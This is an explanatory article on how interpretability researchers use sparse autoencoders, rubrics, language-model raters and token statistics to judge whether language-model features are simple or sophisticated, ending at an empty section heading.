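# How researchers measure whether a language model's internal features are simple or sophisticated

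## What is a feature, and what would make one sophisticated?

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a language model's behaviour by breaking its computation into parts that people can understand. One such part is a feature, a direction in the model's internal activity that is active on some inputs and not on others. Researchers have found features that are active on text in Arabic script, mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and mistakes in computer programs. How much a feature explains depends on what it responds to. For example, one feature might be active on the word "error" and another on code that contains an error. Both could be labelled "errors in code", but only the second would be evidence that the model represents anything about how programs work.

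### From text to internal activity

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Pattern", for example, may be split into "P" and "attern". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total at that position, called the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel, since every later layer takes its input from it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for each possible next token.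 The numbers computed along the way are the model's internal activations.

Neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, are poor units to study, though they are the obvious choice. A single neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic.

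A likely cause is superposition. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A model could therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. The concepts would interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference would be tolerable as long as only a few were present at once. This is a hypothesis, and its proponents at the AI company Anthropic have conceded that it has not been tested much. It does give researchers a reason to look at directions that combine many neurons.

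### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually find these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Its middle layer is much wider than its input, not narrower as in an ordinary autoencoder, and a penalty during training keeps most of that layer at zero for any given token.

The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet has two steps. The encoder takes the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one token and computes a strength for each feature $i$:

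$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a list of learned weights, $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so that a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum over all $F$ features:

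$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

The vector $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the model's activation space. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

$$\text{loss} = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_F)$$

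Here $a_i$ is the strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vector. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active feature in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty includes the decoder vector's length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening the vector to match.

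For example, suppose an SAE reconstructs one token's activations from three features whose strengths, multiplied by the lengths of their vectors, are 4, 2 and 1. With $\lambda = 5$, the value that Templeton and colleagues used, the penalty is 35. A fourth feature with a scaled strength of 1 would raise the penalty to 40, so adding it lowers the total loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than 5. The loss has no term for meaning, so training favors directions that lower the total, whether they track commas or arguments.

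Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were not active on any of 10 million sample tokens.

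### How a feature gets its label

Training produces directions without labels. To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and read the highest-ranked ones, called its top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20. If nearly all of a feature's top examples mention the Golden Gate Bridge, a person or another language model labels the feature "Golden Gate Bridge".

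A feature's strongest examples can make it look more specific than it is. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also activates more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their strongest examples, so they sampled the whole range of activation for their own ratings.

Specificity and sensitivity help measure how well a label fits a feature. Specificity is how often the labelled concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues could check both for a feature they labelled "Arabic script", because Arabic characters occupy known blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of written characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature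 was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Sensitivity was less complete, because the feature was inactive on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature was active.

The Arabic feature meets these standards and is close to monosemantic. It is also simple, since a few lines of code that check character numbers would do nearly the same job. A clean label therefore isn't evidence that a feature is sophisticated. It is also harder to establish that a label is clean when the concept is abstract. Templeton and colleagues report difficulty measuring sensitivity at scale because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of text about a concept.

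### Looking beyond activation

Top-activating examples show when a feature is active, but not what the model does with it. Researchers have several ways to find out.

Steering means setting a feature to an artificially high or low value and watching the output. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum observed value, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Ablation means setting a feature to zero and measuring what the model loses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) defines ablating a set $S$ of features as replacing the activation vector $h$ with $h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$, where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction, and running the rest of the model as usual.

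Ablating features one at a time is slow because each feature at each token needs its own run. Attribution is a faster way to estimate how much a feature contributed to a particular output. It multiplies the feature's activation by the rate at which a small push along the feature's direction would change the output, measured, for instance, as the gap between the scores of two candidate next words. This treats the model as linear, which it is not, but attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8 in the case studies of Templeton and colleagues.

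A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Unlike an SAE, which finds its directions without a preset target, a probe requires researchers to choose a property and supply labelled examples of it. A probe may also pick up information that the model never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* therefore separates the features that a probe relies on from those the model's output is sensitive to, and ablates both sets alongside random features.

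### Four meanings of "sophisticated"

Calling a feature abstract, deep or high-level can mean at least four things: it covers a wide range of inputs, it responds to a concept regardless of wording, its concept takes a lot of computation to detect, or it plays a role in what the model does. A feature can have any one of these properties without the others.

A feature can be active across a wide range of text and still be simple. Few features would cover more varied text than one that is active on every digit. It would appear in recipes, football scores, tax forms and Python code, but a list of ten characters would reproduce it.

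A hypothetical Monday feature might activate on "Monday", "lundi", "Montag" and the equivalents in fifty other languages. It would be somewhat independent of wording, since no single spelling accounts for it. But its concept is just one day of the week, and a list of the translations would be enough to predict when it activates. Sonnet has a similar real feature, which activates on the word "bridge" in several languages. A stricter test of independence would use text that describes the concept without any of its usual words, and the Monday feature might well fail it.

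The amount of computation behind a feature is harder to judge from examples. A feature might be active only on the closing bracket that matches the first opening bracket in a text. To detect it, the model has to track how many brackets are open at each point, but every activation falls on the same character. Someone reading the top-activating examples would probably label the feature "closing bracket" and grade it as trivial.

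Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, offer a way to measure this for a model that classifies images. They train a linear probe at each layer to predict the feature's final value. A feature that probes can already read in the early layers needs little computation, and one that becomes readable only near the end needs a lot. With $n$ layers, the complexity of a feature $z$ on inputs $\mathbf{x}$ is

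$$K(z,\mathbf{x}) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\left(f_\ell(\mathbf{x}) \to z\right)$$

where $f_\ell(\mathbf{x})$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the information about $z$ that a linear probe can extract from it. Colour detectors came out as simple, and detectors of ears and other structured parts as complex. The measure assumes that each layer presents the feature in the form most convenient for a linear probe, and where that fails it overstates the complexity.

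Researchers can't judge how sophisticated a feature is from its label alone. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) gives the example of two features that are both described as being about beauty. One is active on the word itself, while the other is active when a passage describes a beautiful scene, which the model can recognize only from a span of context.

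A feature's role in producing the output is also separate from what it detects, so a feature that detects a single word could still have a large effect. For example, a feature might be active only on the word "Therefore", and when it is active, the model stops working through a problem and states its answer. If that feature were ablated, the model would never conclude.

Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that an earlier method had picked out as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Twenty-one of them were active almost exclusively at the first position of an undisguised request. Steering those 21 raised the rate at which the model withstood one type of jailbreak from 51% to 91%, compared with 63% for a random direction of the same strength. Steering the four that depended on content left the rate at about 50%.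 The useful features marked a position in the text, and there was no sign that they detected harm. Steering a feature can also make a model backtrack in its reasoning, and Lin and colleagues point out that such a feature might represent uncertainty or might only make the word "Wait" more likely.

A feature that takes more computation to produce does not necessarily play a larger role in the model's output. Fel and colleagues found that complex features in their image model tended to matter less to the final decision than simple ones.

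### Where the question arose

The worry about shallow features goes back to the first detailed results with SAEs. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They found features for Arabic script, DNA sequences, and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Many other features responded to a particular token in a particular context. One was most active on "the" in mathematical prose and made words such as "denominator" more likely to follow. In one of the larger SAEs, more than a hundred features responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. The smallest SAEs had features that were active on one token wherever it occurred, such as the "P" at the start of "Pattern".

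A one-layer model has little room for anything else, since only one round of attention and one MLP stand between the token and the prediction. When the same group later studied Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues wrote that the earlier features "reflected a very shallow knowledge of the world". Anthropic, announcing the Sonnet results to a general audience, called the earlier features "rather superficial" and credited the new ones with "depth, breadth, and abstraction". Those terms fit the distinctions above fairly well, since breadth is range, abstraction is mostly independence from wording, and depth is closest to computation. If a feature stays active across languages and on images, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does, that is evidence of breadth and abstraction but little evidence of depth.

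Templeton and colleagues looked in programming for features that would demonstrate "depth and clarity of understanding", because code allows precise statements about whether it is correct and what types its variables have. Whether a line of Python divides by zero isn't open to interpretation the way sarcasm can be. Programming therefore offers some of the certainty that Unicode blocks gave for Arabic script, but for a much more demanding concept. It also allows clean comparisons, since changing one character can break a working function while leaving the rest of the text the same.

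The researchers found a feature for errors in code and another for functions that perform addition. Because they were looking for such features, these two examples can show that the features exist in Sonnet but not how common they are. Code also has surface cues. For example, Python prints "Traceback" above most error messages, so a feature active on that word would in many examples look like a feature for errors.

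## How is a feature graded from simple to complex?

Researchers grade features in two ways. A person or a language model can read a feature's top-activating examples and score the feature on a written scale, or a program can calculate how much of the feature's activity falls on a few tokens. A reader can take meaning into account, but the score depends on the reader and on the examples chosen. The token calculation is repeatable and takes little compute, but it doesn't measure meaning.

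### A rubric with five levels

Anthropic's interpretability team published a five-level rubric in June 2024, in informal notes that it asked readers to treat like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. The team wanted the rubric only to compare ways of training SAEs. The sparsity penalty in a standard SAE pushes feature activations below the values that would give the best reconstruction. Two newer designs reduce this problem. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the K most active features at each token. A Gated SAE uses separate computations for whether a feature is active and how active it is. Both gave more accurate reconstructions than the standard design for a similar number of active features.

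More accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features. The same team had earlier tried a different penalty that improved reconstruction but made the features harder to interpret. This time, raters gave each feature two scores, one for complexity and one for how consistently it followed a pattern.

| Score | Complexity | Example of that complexity | Activation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
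| 1 | A single token | The token "(" | No pattern that a rater can find |
| 2 | A single word, across languages or spellings | Mentions of dog | A broad theme without structure |
| 3 | A phrase, a category or sentence structure | Website URLs | A clear pattern with quite a few exceptions |
| 4 | High-level semantic structure | Return statements in code | A clear pattern with one or two exceptions |
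| 5 | Diverse contexts with an interesting common theme | Feelings of togetherness | A clear pattern without exceptions |

The two scores can vary independently. A feature that is active on every opening bracket and nothing else would get 1 for complexity and 5 for consistency. A feature that is active mostly on expressions of solidarity, but also on a fair amount of unrelated text, might get 5 for complexity and 3 for consistency.

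The raters scored 100 features by hand without knowing which SAE each one came from. For each feature they saw the top-activating passages and further passages from seven bands of activation strength. The team withheld the weakest bands because Gated and TopK SAEs have recognizably different weak activations, so a rater could have guessed which type of SAE a feature came from. The team also doubted that weak activations need to follow a clear pattern.

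The team found no discernible difference between the SAEs' scores and concluded that any real difference must be slight. But the sample had only 100 features, or about 33 for each of the three designs if they were divided evenly. If complexity scores have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two group averages would have a standard error of about 0.25, and the test would miss a true difference of half a point about half the time. The team also cautioned that a couple of unintelligible features could shift the consistency averages considerably.

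The null result gives some reassurance that TopK and Gated SAEs don't achieve their better reconstruction by learning simpler features. But two SAEs could have the same average score whether both had mostly trivial features or both had mostly abstract ones.

The rubric combines several meanings of "sophisticated" in one scale. A feature moves from 1 to 2 by depending less on spelling, and a 5 requires a common theme across a wide range of contexts. No level depends on how much computation the model needs to produce the feature or on how the feature affects the output, so the hypothetical bracket-matching feature would probably get a 1. The levels are only ranks, and nobody has shown that the step from "(" to "dog" is the same size as the step from return statements to togetherness, so an average score of 3 is hard to interpret.

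### GPT-4o as the rater

Hand scoring is practical for 100 features but not for hundreds of thousands. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to score features for complexity. They wanted to know whether models with different designs learn the same features, and suspected that the answer depended on the features' complexity.

They compared two small models that share a tokenizer and a training dataset. Pythia-160M is a transformer. Mamba-130M is a state space model, which has no attention and instead carries a running summary of the text from one token to the next. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They then ran a million tokens of web text through both models and looked for the closest Mamba counterpart of each Pythia feature:

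$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \text{corr}\left(\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{Pythia}}, \mathbf{v}_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{Pythia}}$ lists the activation of Pythia feature $i$ at every token, $\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{Mamba}}$ does the same for Mamba feature $j$, and corr is the Pearson correlation. A value of 1 means the two features rise and fall perfectly together. The average was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. For comparison, the average was 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia.

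Wang and colleagues read through matched pairs of features and found that those with correlations close to 1 were mostly very simple, active on single tokens such as a prefix, a digit or a punctuation mark. More complex features tended to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Most features with very low correlations had no pattern that the researchers could identify.

From reading features, Wang and colleagues had the impression that simpler ones had closer matches in Mamba or in the second Pythia. To check this on more features, they gave GPT-4o the ten top-activating examples of each feature. Each example was 17 tokens long and included the feature's activation at every token. The prompt contained Anthropic's complexity scale with its examples and told GPT-4o to reply with only a number. They used a separate prompt to score consistency in the same way. The complexity scores agreed with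 their impression. GPT-4o gave so few features a 5 that they left that level out of their plot.

The correlation may exaggerate how much more models differ in their complex features than in their simple ones. Two features for the token "(" will be active at exactly the same places, with similar strength. Two features for togetherness could both be accurate, yet one might be more active on a wedding speech and the other on a union meeting, which would lower their correlation. Wang and colleagues offer this explanation themselves.

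Correlations fall from Pythia's early layers to its later ones, and Wang and colleagues infer that later features are more complex. However, features without any pattern also have low correlations, so a larger share of them in the later layers would produce the same trend. A plot of GPT-4o's scores by layer would be more direct evidence.

The shortage of 5s fits the view that rich, abstract features are rare, at least in a model with 160 million parameters. The result may not hold for Claude 3 Sonnet, a far more capable model. The procedure may also have lowered the scores, because GPT-4o was given only ten examples of 17 tokens each, and a feature can depend on text much further back. For example, if a feature is active on "she" only when the woman was introduced as a judge sixty tokens earlier, GPT-4o would be given ten short passages containing "she" and would reasonably score the feature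 1.

Wang and colleagues report no comparison between GPT-4o's scores and scores from human raters, apart from their own informal reading of matched pairs. A comparison would be useful because a model and a person may disagree about what counts as an "interesting" theme. Even if they agreed, they could both be wrong, since a person given the same ten passages would also mistake the judge feature for one about "she".

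### Gap ratio and lexical purity

Token statistics don't depend on what a rater finds interesting. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used them to search for single-token features, which activate mostly on one word or word piece and its variants. The search covered 3.9 million features in six models, using data from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs and the text that activates each feature.

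Their method starts from the 20 strongest activations listed for a feature. The gap ratio measures how far the strongest activation, $v_1$, stands above the next one, $v_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places that the most frequent word occupies, where $n_t$ is the number of places that word $t$ holds:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{\max_t \, n_t}{20}$$

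The program ignores capitalization, so "Follow" and "follow" count as the same word. It also groups words with a common stem, such as "follows" and "followed".

Suppose a feature's two strongest activations are 10 and 6. The gap ratio is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. If 14 of the 20 places contain forms of "triangle", the purity is 14/20 = 0.7. Cho and colleagues require a gap ratio of at least 0.3 and a purity of at least 0.6, so this feature passes both tests. A third test requires the feature's top token to begin a word. Tokenizers usually mark the start of a word with a preceding space, and the test uses that mark to exclude fragments such as "attern".

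The choice of thresholds makes a large difference, as the counts for GPT2-Small, a model with 124 million parameters, show:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Must begin a word | Features found | Label contains the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 81% |

Most of the reduction comes from the whole-word test, which removes more than 90% of the features that pass the other two tests at the chosen thresholds. But being active on a word fragment does not make a feature more sophisticated. Even the token "(", the rubric's example of the lowest level, fails the test when no space precedes it. The 364 features are therefore only those for whole words, and the number of features that depend on a single token of any kind is probably much closer to 4,227.

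The gap ratio can also exclude good examples of single-word features. Cho and colleagues list a feature whose top token is "follow", with a purity of 1.00 and a gap of 0.40. Since every entry on the feature's list is the same word, the gap can only measure the difference between one occurrence or form of "follow" and another. A feature equally active on every form of "follow" would be an even better example of a single-word feature, but it would fail because its gap would be zero.

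A large gap can also arise by chance. Cho and colleagues calculated gaps for activation divided at random among 20 tokens, and 1% of these random gaps exceeded 0.77. Their threshold of 0.3 is far below that, so a gap of 0.3 is weak evidence on its own. They describe the threshold as conservative, but the strictness comes from combining the three tests.

There is better evidence that the features passing all three tests really do represent single tokens. Cho and colleagues compared each feature's direction with the model's input vector for the feature's top token. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.67 for single-token features and 0.39 for the rest. They also calculated which next token each direction would make most likely if it fed straight into the output. This was the feature's own top token for 89% of single-token features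 and 12% of the others. Neither comparison uses the activations used to select the features. Ablation also supports this interpretation, since deleting a single-token feature usually lowers the model's score for its token.

Neuronpedia's labels are a weaker check. They contain the top token for 64% of single-token features and 8% of the others, but they are generated automatically from the text that activates each feature. So if a feature's top examples are full of "Manhattan", its label is likely to include the word.

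The method identifies features at one end of the scale but does not grade the rest. Cho and colleagues call all the remaining features polysemantic, a broader use of the word than usual. A feature that responded to every kind of programming error and to nothing else would be monosemantic by the ordinary definition, but they would classify it as polysemantic, along with features that have no pattern at all.

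### How common are single-token features?

Cho and colleagues report that the prevalence of single-token features is 1.48% in GPT2-Small, 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. Google's two Gemma models have about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. On these figures, single-token features become rarer as models grow, as one would expect if larger models represent more abstract things.

Cho and colleagues calculate these percentages by dividing the number of single-token features in the whole model by the number of features in one layer. GPT2-Small has 364 single-token features and 24,576 features per layer, which gives 1.48%. As a share of all 294,912 features in its 12 layers, the figure is 0.12%. If the Gemma figures follow the same definition, their shares are about 0.02% and 0.003%, since those models have 26 and 42 layers. The decline would then be steeper than in the published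 figures, but single-token features of this strict kind would be a tiny minority in every model.

The models in this series differ in more than size. The SAEs for GPT2-Small have 32 features for every dimension of the model's activity, compared with about 7 for Gemma-2-2B and 5 for Gemma-2-9B. Cho and colleagues found that prevalence in GPT2-Small rose from 0.8% to 1.48% as this ratio increased from 4 to 32. The difference in SAE width could therefore explain a factor of nearly two in the roughly tenfold decline. GPT2-Small also differs from the Gemma models in its tokenizer and training data, and Cho and colleagues regard the comparison between the two Gemma models as the cleanest. However, a comparison of only two models can't establish a general trend.

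The largest difference in their results is between families of SAEs. Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs from the GemmaScope collection, had 46 times the prevalence found in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size with SAEs from the LlamaScope collection. Taken at face value, this would mean that the choice of SAE matters more than model size.

But the ratio appears to rest on very few features. By the published definition, 0.14% of the 16,384 features in a GemmaScope layer is about 23 features. A prevalence 46 times lower in a LlamaScope layer, which has 32,768 features, corresponds to one feature. If the method had found two there, the ratio would have been 23. The publishers of LlamaScope also converted its SAEs to a different activation rule after training, and Cho and colleagues say this conversion alters the activations and makes their method find almost nothing. They treat the 46-fold figure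 as an upper limit on the effect of SAE training because the models, tokenizers and data also differ.

They therefore found single-token features for their ablations with another method, which needs no activations. It compares a feature's direction with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. A feature qualifies if its best match has a cosine similarity above 0.2 and stands out from the next best match more sharply than in 99% of the features in the same layer. By this method, Llama-3.1-8B has 2,872 single-token features, or 0.27% of the total. The layer counts for Gemma-2-9B add up to 3,759, or 0.55%. The two models differ by a factor of two under this method, compared with 46 under the previous one.

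That estimate is also unreliable, because the 99% rule caps it at about 1% of the features in any layer, however many single-token features the layer contains. Cho and colleagues applied the method to eight SAEs of equal width, all trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and six gave estimates between 0.92% and 0.99%. They take this as a sign that the SAE's activation rule has little influence on prevalence in the middle layers. But the 99% rule would produce results just under 1% in any SAE with plenty of candidates.

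The layer profiles are hard to compare for the same reason. In GPT2-Small, 331 of the 364 single-token features (91%) are in the first layer, 17 are in the next, and the remaining ten layers have 16 between them. This makes sense, since the model has combined a token with its context the least in the first layer. Gemma-2-2B has single-token features in all its layers, with no concentration at the start. But the Gemma counts come from the method with the 1% limit, which prevents any layer from holding a large share. Cho and colleagues counted GPT2-Small's features with the gap and purity tests, which have no such limit.

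The kinds of words that single-token features respond to depend less on these choices. In the first layer of GPT2-Small, about two thirds of these features respond to words of middling frequency, ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in the vocabulary, compared with 27% of the other features. Examples include "triangle", "sovereign" and "Manhattan". Very common words such as "the" seldom have a single-token feature, and Cho and colleagues suggest that the model represents them through their context instead. Bricken and colleagues found context-specific features for "the", which fits this explanation.

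### Token concentration and entropy

A purity score depends on 20 activations, while a feature may be active on thousands of tokens. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used two statistics that cover the rest of the activity as well. To calculate them, add up the feature's activation on each distinct token $t$ across a body of text, and call the sum $m_t$. The token's share of the feature's activity is

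$$p_t = \frac{m_t}{\sum_s m_s}$$

Token concentration is the combined share of the 30 tokens that activate the feature most, a set written here as $T_{30}$:

$$C_{30} = \sum_{t \in T_{30}} p_t$$

Normalized entropy measures how evenly the activity is spread. With $V$ distinct tokens, it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln V} \sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Normalized entropy is 0 if all the activity falls on one token and 1 if every token has an equal share. With four tokens whose shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 0.94, and dividing by ln 4 (1.39) gives a normalized entropy of 0.68. A simple feature should have high concentration and low entropy.

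Ma and colleagues used these statistics to decide which layers to search for features that represent reasoning. In Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, on a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions, features in the middle layers had lower concentration and higher entropy than those in the early or late layers. Other models showed similar trends. The usual explanation is that early layers deal with individual words and late layers prepare the next token, so features in the middle layers are least tied to particular words.

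The profile shows where abstract features are most likely to be, but not whether any exist, because a feature can activate on many tokens and still depend on wording. Ma and colleagues then tested middle-to-late-layer features by inserting a few words that tend to activate each one into unrelated text, and many of the features became active.

Concentration also depends on how often a feature is active. If a feature for Byzantine tax law is active on only 40 distinct tokens in a sample of text, the top 30 must account for at least 75% of its activity, even if the feature is highly abstract. A feature for commas would also have high concentration, but because it responds to a specific token. A fair comparison would match features by how many tokens they are active on, or use enough text to capture the range of tokens that activate rare features.

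Entropy has a related weakness when it covers too few tokens. Cho and colleagues found nearly equal average entropies for single-token features (2.23) and the rest (2.28). They may have used only the ten strongest tokens, as one of their related plots does. In that case, both averages are close to the maximum of ln 10, or 2.30, which occurs when all ten tokens are equally active. A feature's strongest tokens all have fairly high activations, so most of the contrast between a narrow feature and a broad one would lie in the tokens further down the list.

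Such statistics work best when the tokens already have categories. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) studied a small model trained on coded hospital records. Its tokens are entries such as a high troponin result or a dose of a sedative, and each belongs to a category such as laboratory tests, medication or diagnoses. The researchers trained SAEs at ten points in the model and compared the input with layer 6.

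At the input, 45.7% of the features were active on only one type of token, compared with 0.5% at layer 6. The average number of token types per feature rose from 2.9 to 29.9. To test whether this spread was orderly, Sainsbury and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over categories, and the average rose from 0.06 to 0.43. Even so, 92% of the layer-6 features had more than half of their activity in a single category. One feature was active on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on ventilators.

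Here the features became broader and mostly stayed coherent, which token counts alone could not have shown. The categories are coarse, though, so a feature active on thirty unrelated laboratory tests would also count as coherent. The SAE reconstructed the input almost perfectly but captured only about 85% of the variance at layer 6, so some of the extra breadth may come from a poorer decomposition. Retraining the SAE from a different random seed reproduced only 21% of the features. Ordinary text has no ready-made categories like these, so anyone repeating the analysis on a language model would have to supply them.

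### Where the grades mislead

High entropy is poor evidence that a feature is sophisticated unless someone has checked that the feature is coherent. A feature that is active on semicolons, Korean surnames, the word "tariff" and the ends of recipes would have low purity and high entropy, and so would a feature for feelings of togetherness. Anthropic's second scale is meant to separate such cases, but the complexity scale has no option for a feature without a theme. A rater who must choose a number from 1 to 5 may well give the first feature a 4 or a 5 because its contexts are so diverse. Complexity scores should therefore cover only features that have already scored well for consistency.

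Weak activity causes the opposite error, making a broad feature look narrow. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on each of 200 occurrences of "error" and at 2 on each of 5,000 other tokens. Its 20 strongest activations all fall on "error", so its purity is 1.0 and GPT-4o would probably score it 1. Yet "error" accounts for only 2,000 of the 12,000 units of activity, or 17%. It is debatable whether the other 83% matters. Anthropic's team doubted that weak activations need to be interpretable, and each one does move the model's internal activity less than a strong one. But 5,000 small contributions could represent something absent from the top examples, and only a statistic that covers the whole range of activity, such as token concentration, would detect them.

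Purity, concentration and entropy also share a limitation that more data wouldn't remove. They describe which tokens are present when a feature is active, but don't count the times those tokens appear and the feature is inactive. The feature for "the" in mathematical prose has a purity of 1.0 if it is never active on another word, even though it is inactive on most occurrences of "the" and the model needs the surrounding text to tell the two cases apart. The bracket-matching feature is a more extreme example.

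The feature's sensitivity to its main token is missing, but it is easy to calculate as the share of that token's occurrences on which the feature is active. If a feature is active on 98% of the occurrences of "triangle", the token explains the feature's activity. If it is active on 3% of the occurrences of "the", its activity also depends on something else in the text. Cho and colleagues partly checked sensitivity for Llama-3.1-8B and found that all 2,872 of their single-token features were active on the expected token at least once in 4,096 passages. This is a very weak test, because a feature that needed a great deal of context could pass it.

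Return statements show how far the two kinds of grade can diverge on the same feature. They are the rubric's example of a 4 because a return statement is part of a program's structure, ending a function and handing back a value. But in Python, Java and C, the statement begins with the word "return". A feature that was active on that word wherever it appeared in code would have a purity near 1.0, and a list with one entry would predict most of its activity. A rater who saw return statements in all of its top examples could correctly label it "return statements in code" and give it a 4, but that would be a grade for the label.

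Two kinds of text would show whether the feature represents the word "return" or the act of returning a value. One is ordinary prose that contains the word, such as "a return ticket to Leeds". The other is code that returns a value without the word, such as a Ruby method that returns the result of its last line. A feature that represents returning a value should be inactive on the prose and active on the last line of the Ruby method. Neither kind of text is likely to appear among the feature's top examples, so a researcher would have to write it or search for it.

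## Does a good explanation score show that a feature is sophisticated?

An explanation score measures how well a short written description predicts when a feature is active. An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers usually have language models write and test the descriptions, a procedure called automated interpretability. A high score is evidence that the description fits the feature, but not that the feature is sophisticated, as the Arabic script feature showed.

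### How a description gets its score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of the procedure. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 top-activating passages and asked for a concise description. They then put together a test set of 100 passages. The feature was active on 50 of them, at varying strengths, and inactive on the other 50, which they drew at random. A separate GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, received the description and predicted for each passage whether the feature was active. The score is the share of correct predictions:

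$$\text{score} = \frac{r + c}{2}$$

Here $r$ is the share of active passages that the judge correctly calls active, and $c$ is the share of inactive passages that it correctly calls inactive. Guessing gives about 0.5. Even with a score of 0.90, a fifth of the passages that activated the feature may not fit its description. The judge could reach that score by rejecting all 50 inactive passages and recognizing only 40 of the 50 active ones.

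Other versions require more detail from the judge. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method for neurons in 2023. In their version, a model predicts how active the neuron is at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. This takes a lot of computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that need less computation, which Paulo and colleagues proposed in 2024. In detection, the judge picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

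None of these tests gives a description a higher score for being abstract. They may even favour simple features, since a judge can apply "the word triangle" more reliably than "feelings of togetherness". The random passages also make it easy for a wrong description to score well. Suppose a feature is active on the word "return" wherever it occurs, but mostly in code. The judge would make almost the same predictions from "the word return" as from "return statements in code", because few random passages contain the word. Both descriptions would score well, although only the first is right.

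### The specificity rubric

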